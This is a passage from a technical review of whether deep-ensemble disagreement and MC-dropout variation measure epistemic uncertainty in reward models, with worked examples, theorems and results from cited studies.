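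Suppose the starting predictions for a training input and a query each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. Suppose also that training moves the query's prediction by 0.8 for each unit it moves the training input's prediction. Once every member fits the training label exactly, the variance at the query is

$$1 - 2(0.8)(0.6) + 0.8^2 = 0.68$$

A Bayesian who took the starting predictions as a prior would move the query's prediction by 0.6 per unit, leaving a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The ensemble matches the posterior in general only if the two quantities are the same up to a constant factor. In an ordinary network they are not, because training changes every layer in ways that the starting predictions do not reflect. He and colleagues conclude that an ordinary deep ensemble trained with squared error cannot be interpreted as a posterior, even at infinite width.

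Their remedy adds to each member a random function that stays fixed during training. This function supplies the variance missing at initialization, so in the infinite-width limit each trained member is an exact posterior sample under a different prior, the one given by the neural tangent kernel. They prove that these ensembles make more conservative predictions than ordinary ones.

Ensemble disagreement also matches Bayesian uncertainty when only the last layer is trained, because the features are then fixed and the model is linear in its trainable parameters. For reward models, the closest equivalent is an ensemble of linear heads on a frozen language model. This design has the best theoretical support, but the heads cannot use any distinction missing from the embedding. Fine-tuning the whole network allows the features to improve, but the exact result no longer applies.

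A looser Bayesian argument for ordinary ensembles doesn't depend on network width. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, point out that a training loss with a penalty on squared weights is the negative logarithm of a posterior density, up to a constant. Each trained network therefore lies at or near a peak of the posterior, and an ensemble averages over several peaks. But adding members does not make the ensemble converge to the true posterior, because no member represents the width of a peak. In the single-weight model, the posterior has only one peak, at 1, so all members trained in the ordinary way would end up there and agree, although the posterior's standard deviation is 0.71.

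McAfee and Barnes describe a debate about whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian. They also note that ensembling methods that provably converge to the posterior have not outperformed ordinary ensembles in practice. That is a reason to use ordinary ensembles, but it doesn't establish what disagreement among their members measures.

### A frequentist defence

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, start from the bootstrap instead of a prior. They show that with a lot of data, the Bayesian mutual information for a yes-or-no label is approximately

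$$I \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2p(1-p)}$$

where Var(p̂) is how much the predicted probability would vary if the data were collected again, and p is the true probability. Applied to the five reward models with gaps of 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 from earlier, with their average probability in place of p, the formula gives 0.10 nats. The exact mutual information among them is 0.11. A variance of 0.01 corresponds to 0.02 nats when p is 50% and 0.056 nats when p is 90%, so the same variance counts for more when the true outcome is nearly certain.

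Fitting a model to many bootstrap samples estimates this variance without a prior. Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of the bootstrap estimate to the Bayesian mutual information approaches 1 as the dataset grows. In a simulation with logistic regression, 100 bootstrap fits closely matched a posterior computed by standard sampling methods. Logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear head, so the result applies directly to this simple reward model.

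Jain and Bates split the bootstrap's estimate into two parts to connect it with ordinary ensembles. The resampling part measures how predictions differ between bootstrap datasets after averaging over random seeds. The seed part measures how they differ between seeds on the same bootstrap dataset. An ordinary ensemble varies only the seed, so its disagreement should resemble the seed part. Jain and Bates tested this on three image datasets and one text dataset. With ensembles of ten, they trained ten networks on the full data and ten on each of ten bootstrap datasets, or 110 in all. For ImageNet, which is much larger, they used ensembles of four.

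| Task | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation between ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The first two numeric columns are slopes of fitted lines, so 0.42 means the resampling part was on average 42% as large as the seed part. The news task is the closest to reward modeling, because each ensemble member was a copy of the same pretrained language model, TinyBERT, with a new random last layer. Jain and Bates conclude that ordinary ensembles succeed because they capture most of an asymptotically correct estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

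The experiments don't meet the theorem's assumptions, which weakens this argument. The theorem assumes that one set of parameters fits the data best and that training finds it. If that were so, the random seed would make no difference, and the whole estimate would come from resampling. In the experiments, however, the part due to the seed was about two to five times as large as the part due to resampling. The theorem therefore supports the resampling part, which ordinary ensembles leave out, and gives no guarantee about the seed part, which they capture.

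Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions of identifiable parameters and a correctly specified model look doubtful for neural networks. The high rank correlations also compare one seed-based quantity with another, so they show that the seed effect is stable when the data is reweighted, but not that it matches a posterior or predicts error. The experiments are still useful in practice because they show that varying only the seed misses a real part of the sensitivity to data. On the news task, that part is about 30% of the total, based on the fitted slope.

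### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Jain and Bates suggest that a developer who wants less uncertain predictions may gain more from a larger ensemble than from more data. Whether the predictions also become more accurate depends on how much of their error the ensemble members share.

Let f₁ to f_K be the members' predictions, f̄ their average and t the true value. Each member's error can be split into its deviation from the average and the error of the average:

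$$f_k - t = (f_k - \bar f) + (\bar f - t)$$

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the average add up to zero, which leaves

$$(\bar f - t)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - t)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - \bar f)^2$$

The squared error of an ensemble's average prediction equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement. This identity holds for any models and any data. Disagreement therefore measures how much error averaging removes, rather than how large the error is.

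Suppose three reward models predict that the reward gap between two responses is 2, 1 and 0. Their average is 1, and their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.67. If the true gap is 1, the models' average squared error is also 0.67, and their average prediction has no error. If the true gap is −2, the models' average squared error is 9.67, and the squared error of their average prediction is 9. The disagreement is 0.67 in both cases because it depends only on the predictions.

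The same holds for probabilities. McAfee and Barnes use a version for the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probability and the outcome for each possible outcome. For the five reward models with gaps from 2 to −1, if the person prefers A, the members' average score is 0.460 and the averaged prediction scores 0.359. If the person prefers B, the scores are 0.765 and 0.664. Averaging lowers the score by 0.101 in both cases, which is twice the variance of the five probabilities.

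Now suppose each member's error is a shared part s plus an independent part with mean zero and variance v. On average, over many ensembles built in the same way:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,v, \qquad \text{squared error of the average} = s^2 + \frac{v}{K}$$

With five members and v = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.8. The expected squared error of the average is 0.2 if s = 0 and 4.2 if s = 2. Adding members reduces v/K but leaves s² unchanged. In the summarisation project where labellers favoured copied opening sentences, a larger ensemble would have learned the same preference for copying, and its members would have disagreed very little about it.

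In the linear-Gaussian case, disagreement predicts the error of the ensemble's average even though it measures only the independent part of the members' error. This is because, given the data, the true value has the same distribution as each member's prediction. The average of a very large ensemble is the posterior mean, so its expected squared error is the posterior variance, and all of that error is shared by the members. The members scatter around the average with the same variance because the recipe gives each one a draw from the correct prior and the correct amount of label noise.

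Disagreement predicts the error of an ensemble's average when the independent scatter is large on the same inputs as the shared error. The recipe for linear models guarantees this. In an ordinary ensemble, the scatter comes from random seeds, and nothing in training matches it to the size of the shared error. The two may still rise together, since both tend to be smaller where there is a lot of good data. But when the members make the same confident mistake for a common reason, such as biased labels or a misleading feature of the pretrained model, they disagree little even though the error is large.

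### When training removes the disagreement

Young argues in a June 2026 preprint that ensemble disagreement reflects the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty. The argument is based on two theorems about different kinds of training. With one kind, disagreement falls to zero while the uncertainty remains. With the other, the amount of disagreement depends on a setting the developer chooses.

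The earlier example of a hidden coin that decides which answer about inheritance law people prefer can also illustrate the theorem about disagreement falling to zero. Suppose people choose the coin's favoured answer 90% of the time. Someone who knew how the coin had landed would have 0.325 nats of uncertainty about the next choice. Without that knowledge, the uncertainty is 0.693 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is epistemic. In an ensemble of posterior samples, about half of the members would predict 90% and the other half 10%, so their mutual information would also be 0.368 nats.

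Young considers predictors trained over many datasets, each with its own hidden coin. The predictor sees a dataset with no clue about the coin, predicts a choice on the missing topic, and is then trained on the actual choice. Always predicting 50% gives the lowest loss across all these datasets. With enough training, every ensemble member learns to predict 50%, so the members no longer disagree.

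In the experiment, ensembles of eight small networks had a mutual information of 0.231 nats early in training. After 3,000 times as much training, it had fallen to 0.00035 nats, while the true value stayed at 0.368 nats. The early figure came from the random starting weights, so it wasn't a good estimate either.

This theorem is narrower than Young's general conclusion. It concerns models that learn from many datasets how to make predictions from a new one. An ordinary reward model trains on a single set of comparisons. If that set includes nothing about inheritance law, the loss does not push the ensemble members towards 50%, or any other common answer, on that topic. The result would be more relevant to a reward model trained on many people's choices to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples, because that model learns from many small datasets.

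### When the starting weights set the disagreement

Young's other theorem is closer to ordinary reward models. It concerns a linear model with more weights than training examples, so that many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly. Each member draws its starting weights from a Gaussian with variance α² in every direction, and then gradient descent minimises the squared error on labels without noise. The variance of the members' predictions at a query x is

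$$\alpha^2\,\|P_N x\|^2$$

where P_N x is the part of x that lies outside every direction found in the training data.

In a simple example, each ensemble member is a linear model with two weights, trained on the single input (1, 0) with a label of 3. A member starts with weights (a, b). The second feature is zero in the training example, so the gradient for the second weight is always zero. Training therefore changes only the first weight, and the final weights are (3, b). At the query (1, 0), every member predicts 3, so the variance is zero. At (0, 1) and (1, 1), the predictions are b and 3 + b, which both have variance α².

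If the true weights have a Gaussian prior with variance τ² in every direction, the label fixes the first weight at 3 and leaves the second with its prior distribution. The exact posterior variances at the three queries are therefore 0, τ² and τ². The ensemble ranks the queries exactly as the posterior does, but its nonzero variances are (α/τ)² times the exact values. With τ = 1, the ensemble's variance is 100 times too small when α = 0.1 and nine times too large when α = 3.

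Young tested the formula on linear models with 60 weights and 20 training examples. Ensembles of 256 members matched it with a median relative error of 1.9% as α varied over 2.5 orders of magnitude. The ensemble variance equalled the true posterior variance only where α equalled τ.

Young takes this as evidence that disagreement reflects an optimiser setting, not epistemic uncertainty. That is true of its overall size, but the other factor in the formula, ‖P_N x‖², depends on the query and the data. Under a prior that is equal in all directions, this factor is exactly the posterior variance divided by τ². Such an ensemble would be reliable for choosing which cases to send for human review. It could also be used to discount rewards, once the developer had tuned a single multiplier.

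The ranking can fail if the prior variance is not the same in all directions. Suppose there is a third weight, and the prior variances of the second and third weights are 4 and 0.25. The posterior variance is 4 at the query (0, 1, 0) and 1 at (0, 0, 2), but the ensemble variance is α² at the first and 4α² at the second, so the order is reversed. Nobody knows the right prior over human preferences in a language model's feature space, and there is little reason to expect its variance to be the same in all directions.

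Noise in the labels causes a further problem. If the label in the two-weight example has noise of variance 1 and the prior variance is also 1, the posterior variance of the first weight is 1/2, not zero. An ensemble trained on a single noisy label still fits it exactly, so its variance does not change:

| Query | Squared length outside the data | Ensemble variance (α = 0.1) | Posterior variance, exact label | Posterior variance, noisy label |
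|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1.1) | 1.21 | 0.0121 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

With a noisy label, the posterior is most uncertain about (1, 1), but the ensemble disagrees most about (0, 1.1). No single multiplier can correct this, because the ensemble has no variance in the direction the data covers. Osband and colleagues avoid the problem by perturbing the labels. This step matters for reward models because human comparisons are noisy.

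### From the theorems to fine-tuned reward models

The exact results assume squared error, a linear model and training until the loss reaches its minimum. They also assume that the ensemble members' starting points are drawn independently from the right distribution. Reward models usually meet none of these conditions.

The logistic loss for a single comparison, −log σ(g), keeps falling as the gap g grows, so without a penalty on the weights, training doesn't stop at any finite gap. With squared error, a member stops changing once it matches the label. Suppose a linear reward model learns with the logistic loss from one comparison, whose two responses differ by one unit in a single feature. Two members start with weights of −1 and 1 on that feature. After 1,000 gradient steps of size 0.1, their weights are about 4.55 and 4.60, and both predict a 99% chance that people prefer the chosen response.

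A Bayesian with a standard normal prior would have learned much less from one comparison, ending with a posterior mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.91 for the weight. The ensemble members agree closely because they have had the same training, even though there is little evidence for their answer. A penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values would limit this effect, but it would not make the members exact posterior samples. Antorán and colleagues extend sample-then-optimise to classification by first replacing the posterior with a Gaussian, using the Laplace approximation described earlier, so the samples are only as good as that approximation.

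Early stopping leaves some of the initial disagreement even where there is data. In a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error, the difference between two members shrinks fastest in the directions that the data covers best. Suppose 100 training examples vary by one unit in one feature only, and a single example varies by one unit in another feature only. If training stops when the spread in the first direction is 0.7% of its starting value, the spread in the second is still 95%. With prior and noise variances of 1, the posterior standard deviations would be 10% and 71% of their prior values. The ensemble is correctly more uncertain in the second direction, but the ratio between its two percentages is about 140, compared with 7 for the posterior. Longer training would increase the ensemble's ratio without any change in the data. Young describes practical ensembles, with limited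 training and tuned starting weights, as falling between the two theorems, and gives no formula for these cases.

The shared pretrained model is probably the largest departure from the theory. Sample-then-optimise needs the members' starting points to vary as much as the plausible reward functions do. Fine-tuned members all start from the same language model and differ only in the new last layer. In the two-weight example, this is like giving every member the same starting value for b. The members would agree perfectly at the query (0, 1), even though no training example involved the second feature.

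A random last layer creates some initial disagreement, but only about distinctions the pretrained model already represents. Fine-tuning could add other distinctions, but all the members would learn them from the same comparisons. The members are likely to share any error the representation causes. The size of the initial disagreement also depends on the scale of the last layer's random weights, which developers usually choose to make training stable, not to express a belief about human preferences.

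Low-rank adapters fit the theorems even less well, because they change nothing at the start and so contribute no initial disagreement. Members differ in the random matrix A, which determines the directions in which the early steps of training can change the model, so they may generalise differently from the same comparisons. Young's formula does not describe this source of disagreement, because it assumes that all members learn through the same features.

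Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the ensemble members separately, so each member starts from a different language model. This comes closer to drawing each starting point from a prior. However, the models share an architecture and a source of text, and the researchers did not choose the differences between them to match any stated uncertainty about the reward. The linear theory gives reason to expect such an ensemble to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, but it does not justify treating the amount of disagreement as the size of the error.

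## What variation between dropout passes measures

Ensemble members disagree because each was trained separately, while dropout passes all come from one trained network and differ only in which units are turned off. The main argument for treating the variation between passes as uncertainty comes from Gal and Ghahramani's *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), which presents dropout training as approximating a Bayesian posterior. Preference learning often uses dropout only before the last layer, where the variation has an exact formula that does not include the number of comparisons.

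### Dropout training as approximate inference

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights ω of a large network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. If KL divergence measures the closeness, this amounts to minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(\omega)}\big[\log P(\text{labels} \mid \omega)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,P(\omega)\big)$$

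where P(ω) is the prior. The first term is low when weights drawn from q fit the labels, and the second is low when q stays near the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani choose a q that behaves like dropout. Let p be the dropout rate, meaning the chance that a unit is off. Each layer has a matrix M of ordinary weights, and a draw from q is

$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z_1,\dots,z_K), \qquad z_j = 0 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 1$$

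Column j of M holds the weights on the output of unit j, so setting that column to zero switches the unit off. Dropout training already estimates the first term of the objective, because it draws one random pattern of switched-off units per training example and computes the loss under that pattern. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is approximately a penalty on squared weights, or weight decay. Training a network with dropout and suitable weight decay therefore fits q.

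The prediction is the average over passes, and the variance of a new label is the variance across passes plus 1/τ, where τ is the assumed precision of the label noise. For N training examples, dropout probability p, weight decay λ and a prior length-scale l (how smooth the functions are expected to be), the derivation gives τ = (1 − p)l²/(2Nλ). In a reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula already accounts for randomness in people's choices, so the variance across passes has to represent all of the epistemic uncertainty.

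One step in the derivation needs repair because the distribution q puts all its probability on a finite set of points, which makes its KL divergence from a continuous prior infinite. Gal discusses this problem in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his thesis *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016). The original derivation replaces each point with a narrow Gaussian, but the resulting bound gets looser as the Gaussians get narrower. A prior defined only on the numbers a computer can represent removes the problem and leads to the same training procedure.

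A more serious limitation is that q has no separate variance parameter. A Gaussian approximation has a mean and a variance for each weight, and training can shrink the variance as evidence accumulates. With dropout, a weight is either at its trained value m or at zero, so its variance is p(1 − p)m². If p is fixed, the only way to reduce the variance is to make the weight smaller.

### The variance of a last-layer reward

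Suppose the last layer computes a reward as a weighted sum of features φⱼ, and call aⱼ = wⱼφⱼ the contribution of feature j. With the usual rescaling, the average reward stays at Σaⱼ, and the variance across passes is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j (w_j\varphi_j)^2$$

The earlier example had contributions of 1.2, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.5 and a dropout rate of 10%. The squares of the contributions add up to 2.58, so the variance is 2.58/9 = 0.29 and the standard deviation is 0.54.

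If one feature contributes all of a reward of 4 and p is 0.5, each pass gives either 8 or 0. The standard deviation is 4, however many comparisons the developer used to train the model. If 100 features contribute 0.04 each, the reward is still 4 but the standard deviation is 0.4. The variation therefore measures how much the reward depends on a few large contributions.

The standard deviation also grows in proportion to the reward, because doubling every contribution doubles both. If several responses have positive rewards and their contributions come in the same proportions, subtracting a fixed multiple of the standard deviation scales all their rewards by the same factor. Their ranking doesn't change as long as the multiple is small enough to keep the rewards positive.

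### Why more comparisons need not reduce it

Ian Osband objected in a 2016 workshop paper that the dropout distribution does not concentrate as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues later corrected the derivation and proved more generally that, if training minimises the average loss plus a fixed penalty, copying every example in the dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They call the result "somewhat contrived", but it holds for every network architecture.

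Training can still affect the variation through the weights and features. With squared error, the expected loss on a label y under last-layer dropout is

$$\Big(y - \sum_j a_j\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j a_j^2$$

The second term is the dropout variance, so training acts to reduce it, mostly by spreading the reward over many features. But each example adds one copy of both terms, so doubling the data doubles the weight on both fitting the labels and reducing the variance, and the best trade-off between them doesn't change.

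The logistic loss works similarly. To a second-order approximation, dropout adds ½σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) times the variance of the gap g between two rewards to the loss. The multiplier is 0.125 when the predicted preference is 50% and 0.023 when the gap is 3, so training does little to reduce the gap's variance when the prediction is confident.

More data can even increase the variation. Take the single-weight model from the previous section, with prior and noise variances of 1 and an average label of 2. *Deep Insights* gives the exact solution for dropout in linear regression, from which one can work out the following standard deviations at a dropout rate of 50%:

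| Observations of the feature | Exact posterior | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 99 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

This order is backwards, because uncertainty should fall as evidence accumulates. With no observations, the prior pulls the weight to zero, and a zero weight gives no variation. With more evidence, the prior matters less, so the weight grows and the variation grows with it. A reward model would behave this way if its last layer had a feature that never varied in the comparisons. Weight decay would shrink the feature's weight, and dropout would then indicate certainty about responses that differ only in that feature.

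Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, tested a corrected version of Osband's formula on a linear network with 500 weights and labels averaging 10. The formula predicts a variance of 0.050 at a dropout rate of 20% and 0.199 at 50%, regardless of label noise. They measured 0.058 and 0.214, which rose to 0.076 and 0.249 with much noisier labels. They attribute the differences to sampling noise, but that should be small over a million passes, so slightly unequal weights are a more likely cause. The dropout rate still affected the variance far more than label noise did.

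Verdoja and Kyrki found that training could eliminate the variation completely in a small nonlinear network fitted to a noisy constant. When the last layer had a bias term, which dropout doesn't affect, training set all the weights to zero and stored the constant in the bias. This can't happen in a reward model, because a constant added to every reward cancels out of every comparison.

Variation that never shrinks leads to worse decisions. Osband and colleagues consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options by drawing one random set of predictions and taking the option that looks better. If d units estimate the better option's reward and each is dropped with probability p, all of them are dropped with probability pᵈ in every round, no matter how much the agent has learned. The agent therefore keeps choosing the worse option at some minimum rate, and its total loss grows in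 proportion to the number of rounds. With a reasonable posterior, the loss grows only about logarithmically.

### One pattern for both responses

The same algebra gives the variance of the gap between two rewards, with the same units off for both responses or with different ones. Write aⱼ and bⱼ for the contributions of feature j to responses A and B. With one shared pattern, or mask, dropping a unit removes aⱼ − bⱼ from the gap, so

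$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j (a_j - b_j)^2$$

With a separate mask for each response, the two variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j (a_j^2 + b_j^2)$$

Suppose A has the contributions from before (1.2, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.5), and B differs only in the last, which is 0.1. The gap between their rewards is 0.4. At a dropout rate of 10%, the gap's standard deviation is 0.13 with a shared mask and 0.74 with separate masks. Most of the variation with separate masks comes from the three features that contribute equally to both responses. Sharing a mask can also increase the variance. If a feature adds 1 to A's reward and subtracts 1 from B's, a shared mask gives twice the variance of separate masks.

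The Bayesian interpretation also requires both responses to share a mask. Each mask gives one set of weights, and so one reward function. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a choice from the gap between two rewards under the same function, so taking A's reward from one function and B's from another doesn't correspond to any hypothesis about what people want. During training, separate masks would also penalise every feature that the two responses have in common. Standard dropout layers draw a new mask for each item in a batch, so developers have to set up the sharing deliberately.

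A later step can lose the benefit of shared masks by computing a separate interval for each response's reward, which ignores the fact that the two rewards rise and fall together. *RewardUQ* computes such intervals and gets the largest plausible gap by subtracting the bottom of B's interval from the top of A's. For the two responses above, separate intervals of two standard deviations on each side put A's chance of being preferred between 16% and 92%. Two standard deviations on each side of the gap itself, measured with shared masks, put it between 53% and 66%.

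### Learning the dropout rate from the data

If a fixed rate is the problem, an obvious reply is to let the data choose it. The variational objective allows this once it includes a term that a fixed rate makes irrelevant:

$$-\frac{K}{N}H(p)$$

Here H is the entropy from the formula for mutual information, and K is the number of inputs to the layer. This term pulls the dropout rate towards 50%, though less strongly as N grows, while the loss on the labels pulls it towards zero. Gal proves that in linear regression the best rate goes to zero as the amount of data grows without limit, provided every feature varies, so the approximate posterior does eventually collapse to a point.

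*Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) makes the idea practical. Gradient descent can't adjust the dropout rate when each unit is either on or off, so the method multiplies each unit by a random number that is usually very close to 0 or 1 but can fall anywhere between them. In a test in *Deep Insights*, a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units was trained on 10 to 10,000 points from a noisy straight line. As the amount of data grew, the learned rates fell from near 50% in most layers to between 10% and 20%.

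The variation between function draws also fell, so the objection that more data makes no difference doesn't apply when dropout rates are learned. But the standard deviation between draws stayed roughly between 0.6 and 1.1, whereas for a model known to be a straight line, a thousandfold increase in data would cut the posterior standard deviation by a factor of about 32.

In the single-weight model, dropout can instead understate the uncertainty. With an average label of 2, the same objective gives a learned dropout rate of 27% after one observation and about one in 80 million after ten. After ten observations, the dropout standard deviation is 0.0002, while the exact posterior's is 0.30. Dropout allows only the trained value and zero, so the learned rate depends on whether zero is still a plausible weight. Ten labels averaging 2 almost rule out zero, so the rate becomes tiny even though other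 weights, such as 1.5, are still plausible.

Gal also reports mixed results from optimising the dropout rate. In one experiment, better values of the objective coincided with better test predictions when the assumed noise precision was 20 or 50. When it was 10, the objective was better at a rate of 50% than with no dropout, although the test predictions were worse. He suggests, among other explanations, that the rate may be part of the model and not something variational inference should adjust. Osband and colleagues note that *Concrete Dropout* has no guarantee on how fast it converges or how far it is from exact inference.

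There are other methods for setting the rate, such as the one in *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021). *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) still says there are no firm rules for choosing it, and that the choice depends on the layer, the dataset and the amount of data. In a reward model with last-layer dropout, a single learned rate also can't change which responses are more uncertain than others unless the weights or features change too. The factor p/(1 − p) is the same for every response, so changing it scales all the uncertainties by the same proportion.

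### Dropout in more layers

Another reply is that last-layer dropout leaves out most of the original method. The appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) states the equivalence for networks with dropout before every weight layer. Dropout before the last layer alone treats the features as known exactly, even though training on the comparisons may have changed them too.

With nonlinear layers after the dropout, the simple formula no longer holds. Training can make the later layers insensitive to missing units on inputs like the training data, but it doesn't directly encourage this elsewhere, so the variation could be larger on unfamiliar inputs. Gal and Ghahramani tested dropout on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far beyond the data, a five-layer network predicted a nonsensical value, but its dropout passes varied widely there. The size of the variation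 depended on the network's design, however. When they changed its nonlinear function, they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the uncertainty visible.

Verdoja and Kyrki suggest that nonlinear layers after the last dropout layer also weaken the link between the variation and the size of the output. When outputs vary widely, they recommend considering dropout only in the inner layers, the reverse of the usual arrangement in preference learning. Neither change makes the variation shrink properly with more data while the dropout rate is fixed. Osband and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on growing datasets. Its dropout variation did not converge, while a bootstrap ensemble behaved much more reasonably.

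Dropout estimates may still rank candidates usefully when their absolute values are wrong. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that dropout compressed estimates of mutual information into a fairly narrow range. Such estimates might be good enough for picking the highest-scoring candidate to label, but the thesis required meaningful absolute values, so it used a different approximation.

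### Whether the result is Bayesian

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) make the most direct later criticism in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, where they conclude that the method is "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a model with ten weights to data generated by a model of the same form. Each weight could be on or off, giving 1,024 possible functions. None of these was the true function, so the dropout posterior assigned it zero probability, while Gaussian approximations gave it a positive density.

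Taken alone, this objection is too strict a test of uncertainty estimates, because a finite ensemble of reward models also gives zero probability to every function outside it. Le Folgoc and colleagues' point about where the functions lie matters more. One vector of trained weights determines all 1,024 of them, and dropout produces several clusters of functions even when the true posterior has a single peak. Enlarging an ensemble built by the exact linear recipe makes it approximate the posterior more closely, but more dropout passes only estimate the variation around one trained network more precisely. If that network has learned to reward copied opening sentences, every pass uses weights from a network with that mistake.

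Le Folgoc and colleagues also offer a more charitable interpretation, in which dropout changes the model by adding a prior belief that some weights are zero. Training then finds a single best value for each weight, but it doesn't update the prior distribution of the on-off variables that set weights to zero. On this reading, the variation between passes comes from that prior.

Such an approximation is less necessary when only the last layer is uncertain. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) freezes a network's features and samples the last layer's weights from their posterior under the Bradley-Terry model. It reports drawing 100,000 reward functions in five minutes on a laptop. The spread of these samples reflects how many comparisons bear on each feature, but not uncertainty about the features themselves.

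## Whether disagreement tracks error in image recognition and other standard tasks

No theorem guarantees that disagreement matches error in deep networks as they are trained in practice. Researchers trust ensembles mainly because of experiments in supervised learning, where every test example has a known label, so the error can be computed. These experiments can show that disagreement rises with error on a given dataset, but they rarely show why, and few involve anything like a reward model.

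Many of them also score the ensemble's averaged prediction instead of its disagreement. That average can be uncertain even when the members agree, so a good score is only indirect evidence that disagreement tracks error.

### The first deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the method that is now standard. The networks differ only in their random seeds, and the ensemble averages their predicted probabilities. Training the networks on bootstrap samples made the results worse.

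On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of test photographs, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%. The negative log-likelihood, which averages −log of the probability given to the correct label, fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. On both measures, five networks gave almost 90% of the improvement that ten did. "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles", which reports these results, recommends an ensemble of five.

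Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. None of the ten possible answers is right for a letter, so a good model should spread its probability over several. The entropy of the ensemble's predictions on letters rose as they added members, much faster than with the same number of dropout passes. For some letters, dropout still put almost all the probability on one digit. Networks trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a similar result.

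They examined disagreement itself only by looking at examples. The networks in the ensemble disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit, and agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. All the networks may make the same mistake when an input lies outside the training data but resembles something in it.

A small regression experiment on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve gave early evidence that the size of the disagreement among networks may be an unreliable measure of uncertainty. Using the variance among five networks trained with squared error, which was already common practice, worked less well than training networks to predict the noise variance too.

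### Corrupted photographs and unfamiliar text

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of ten models with several other methods on data increasingly different from the training set. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. Most methods had similarly low calibration error when the distortion was mild, but ensembles had the lowest calibration error and the highest accuracy when it was strong.

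Temperature scaling, which requires less computation than an ensemble, divides a trained network's outputs by one constant, chosen to make its probabilities match the observed frequencies on held-out data. It worked well on ordinary photographs, but its calibration error grew considerably as the images became more distorted. A reward model that is well calibrated on held-out comparisons could likewise be badly calibrated on the responses a policy later generates.

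Applying dropout only before the last layer, as preference learning often does, worked worse on distorted photographs than a single network without dropout. Ovadia and colleagues found the same with text. They trained a small recurrent network to sort messages from ten internet newsgroups, then tested it on messages from ten other newsgroups and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Last-layer dropout gave more confident wrong answers than the single network, and only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar newsgroups. This is unsurprising because the formula for last-layer dropout contains no measure of how far an input is from the training data.

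Ensembles did not perform best on every task. On handwritten digits, a variational approximation to the posterior handled shift better. On a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, dropout had a better Brier score once researchers had replaced more than 60% of the categorical features with random values. More importantly, every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. Those from ensembles worsened more slowly than most. This is a reason to prefer ensembles, but it does not mean that their uncertainty estimates reliably indicate errors.

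### Why seeds matter, and whether a larger network would do

In *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated why random starting weights work so well. They compared the predictions of separately trained networks with those of variants sampled around a single trained network, including dropout variants. The variants could differ substantially in their weights yet make similar predictions. Networks from different random starts made much more varied predictions at similar accuracy, so they had learned different functions.

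This explains why an ensemble can disagree more than a set of dropout passes, but not why the disagreement should fall on the inputs that the networks get wrong. The networks in that experiment also started from entirely random weights, whereas reward models fine-tuned from the same language model start much closer together.

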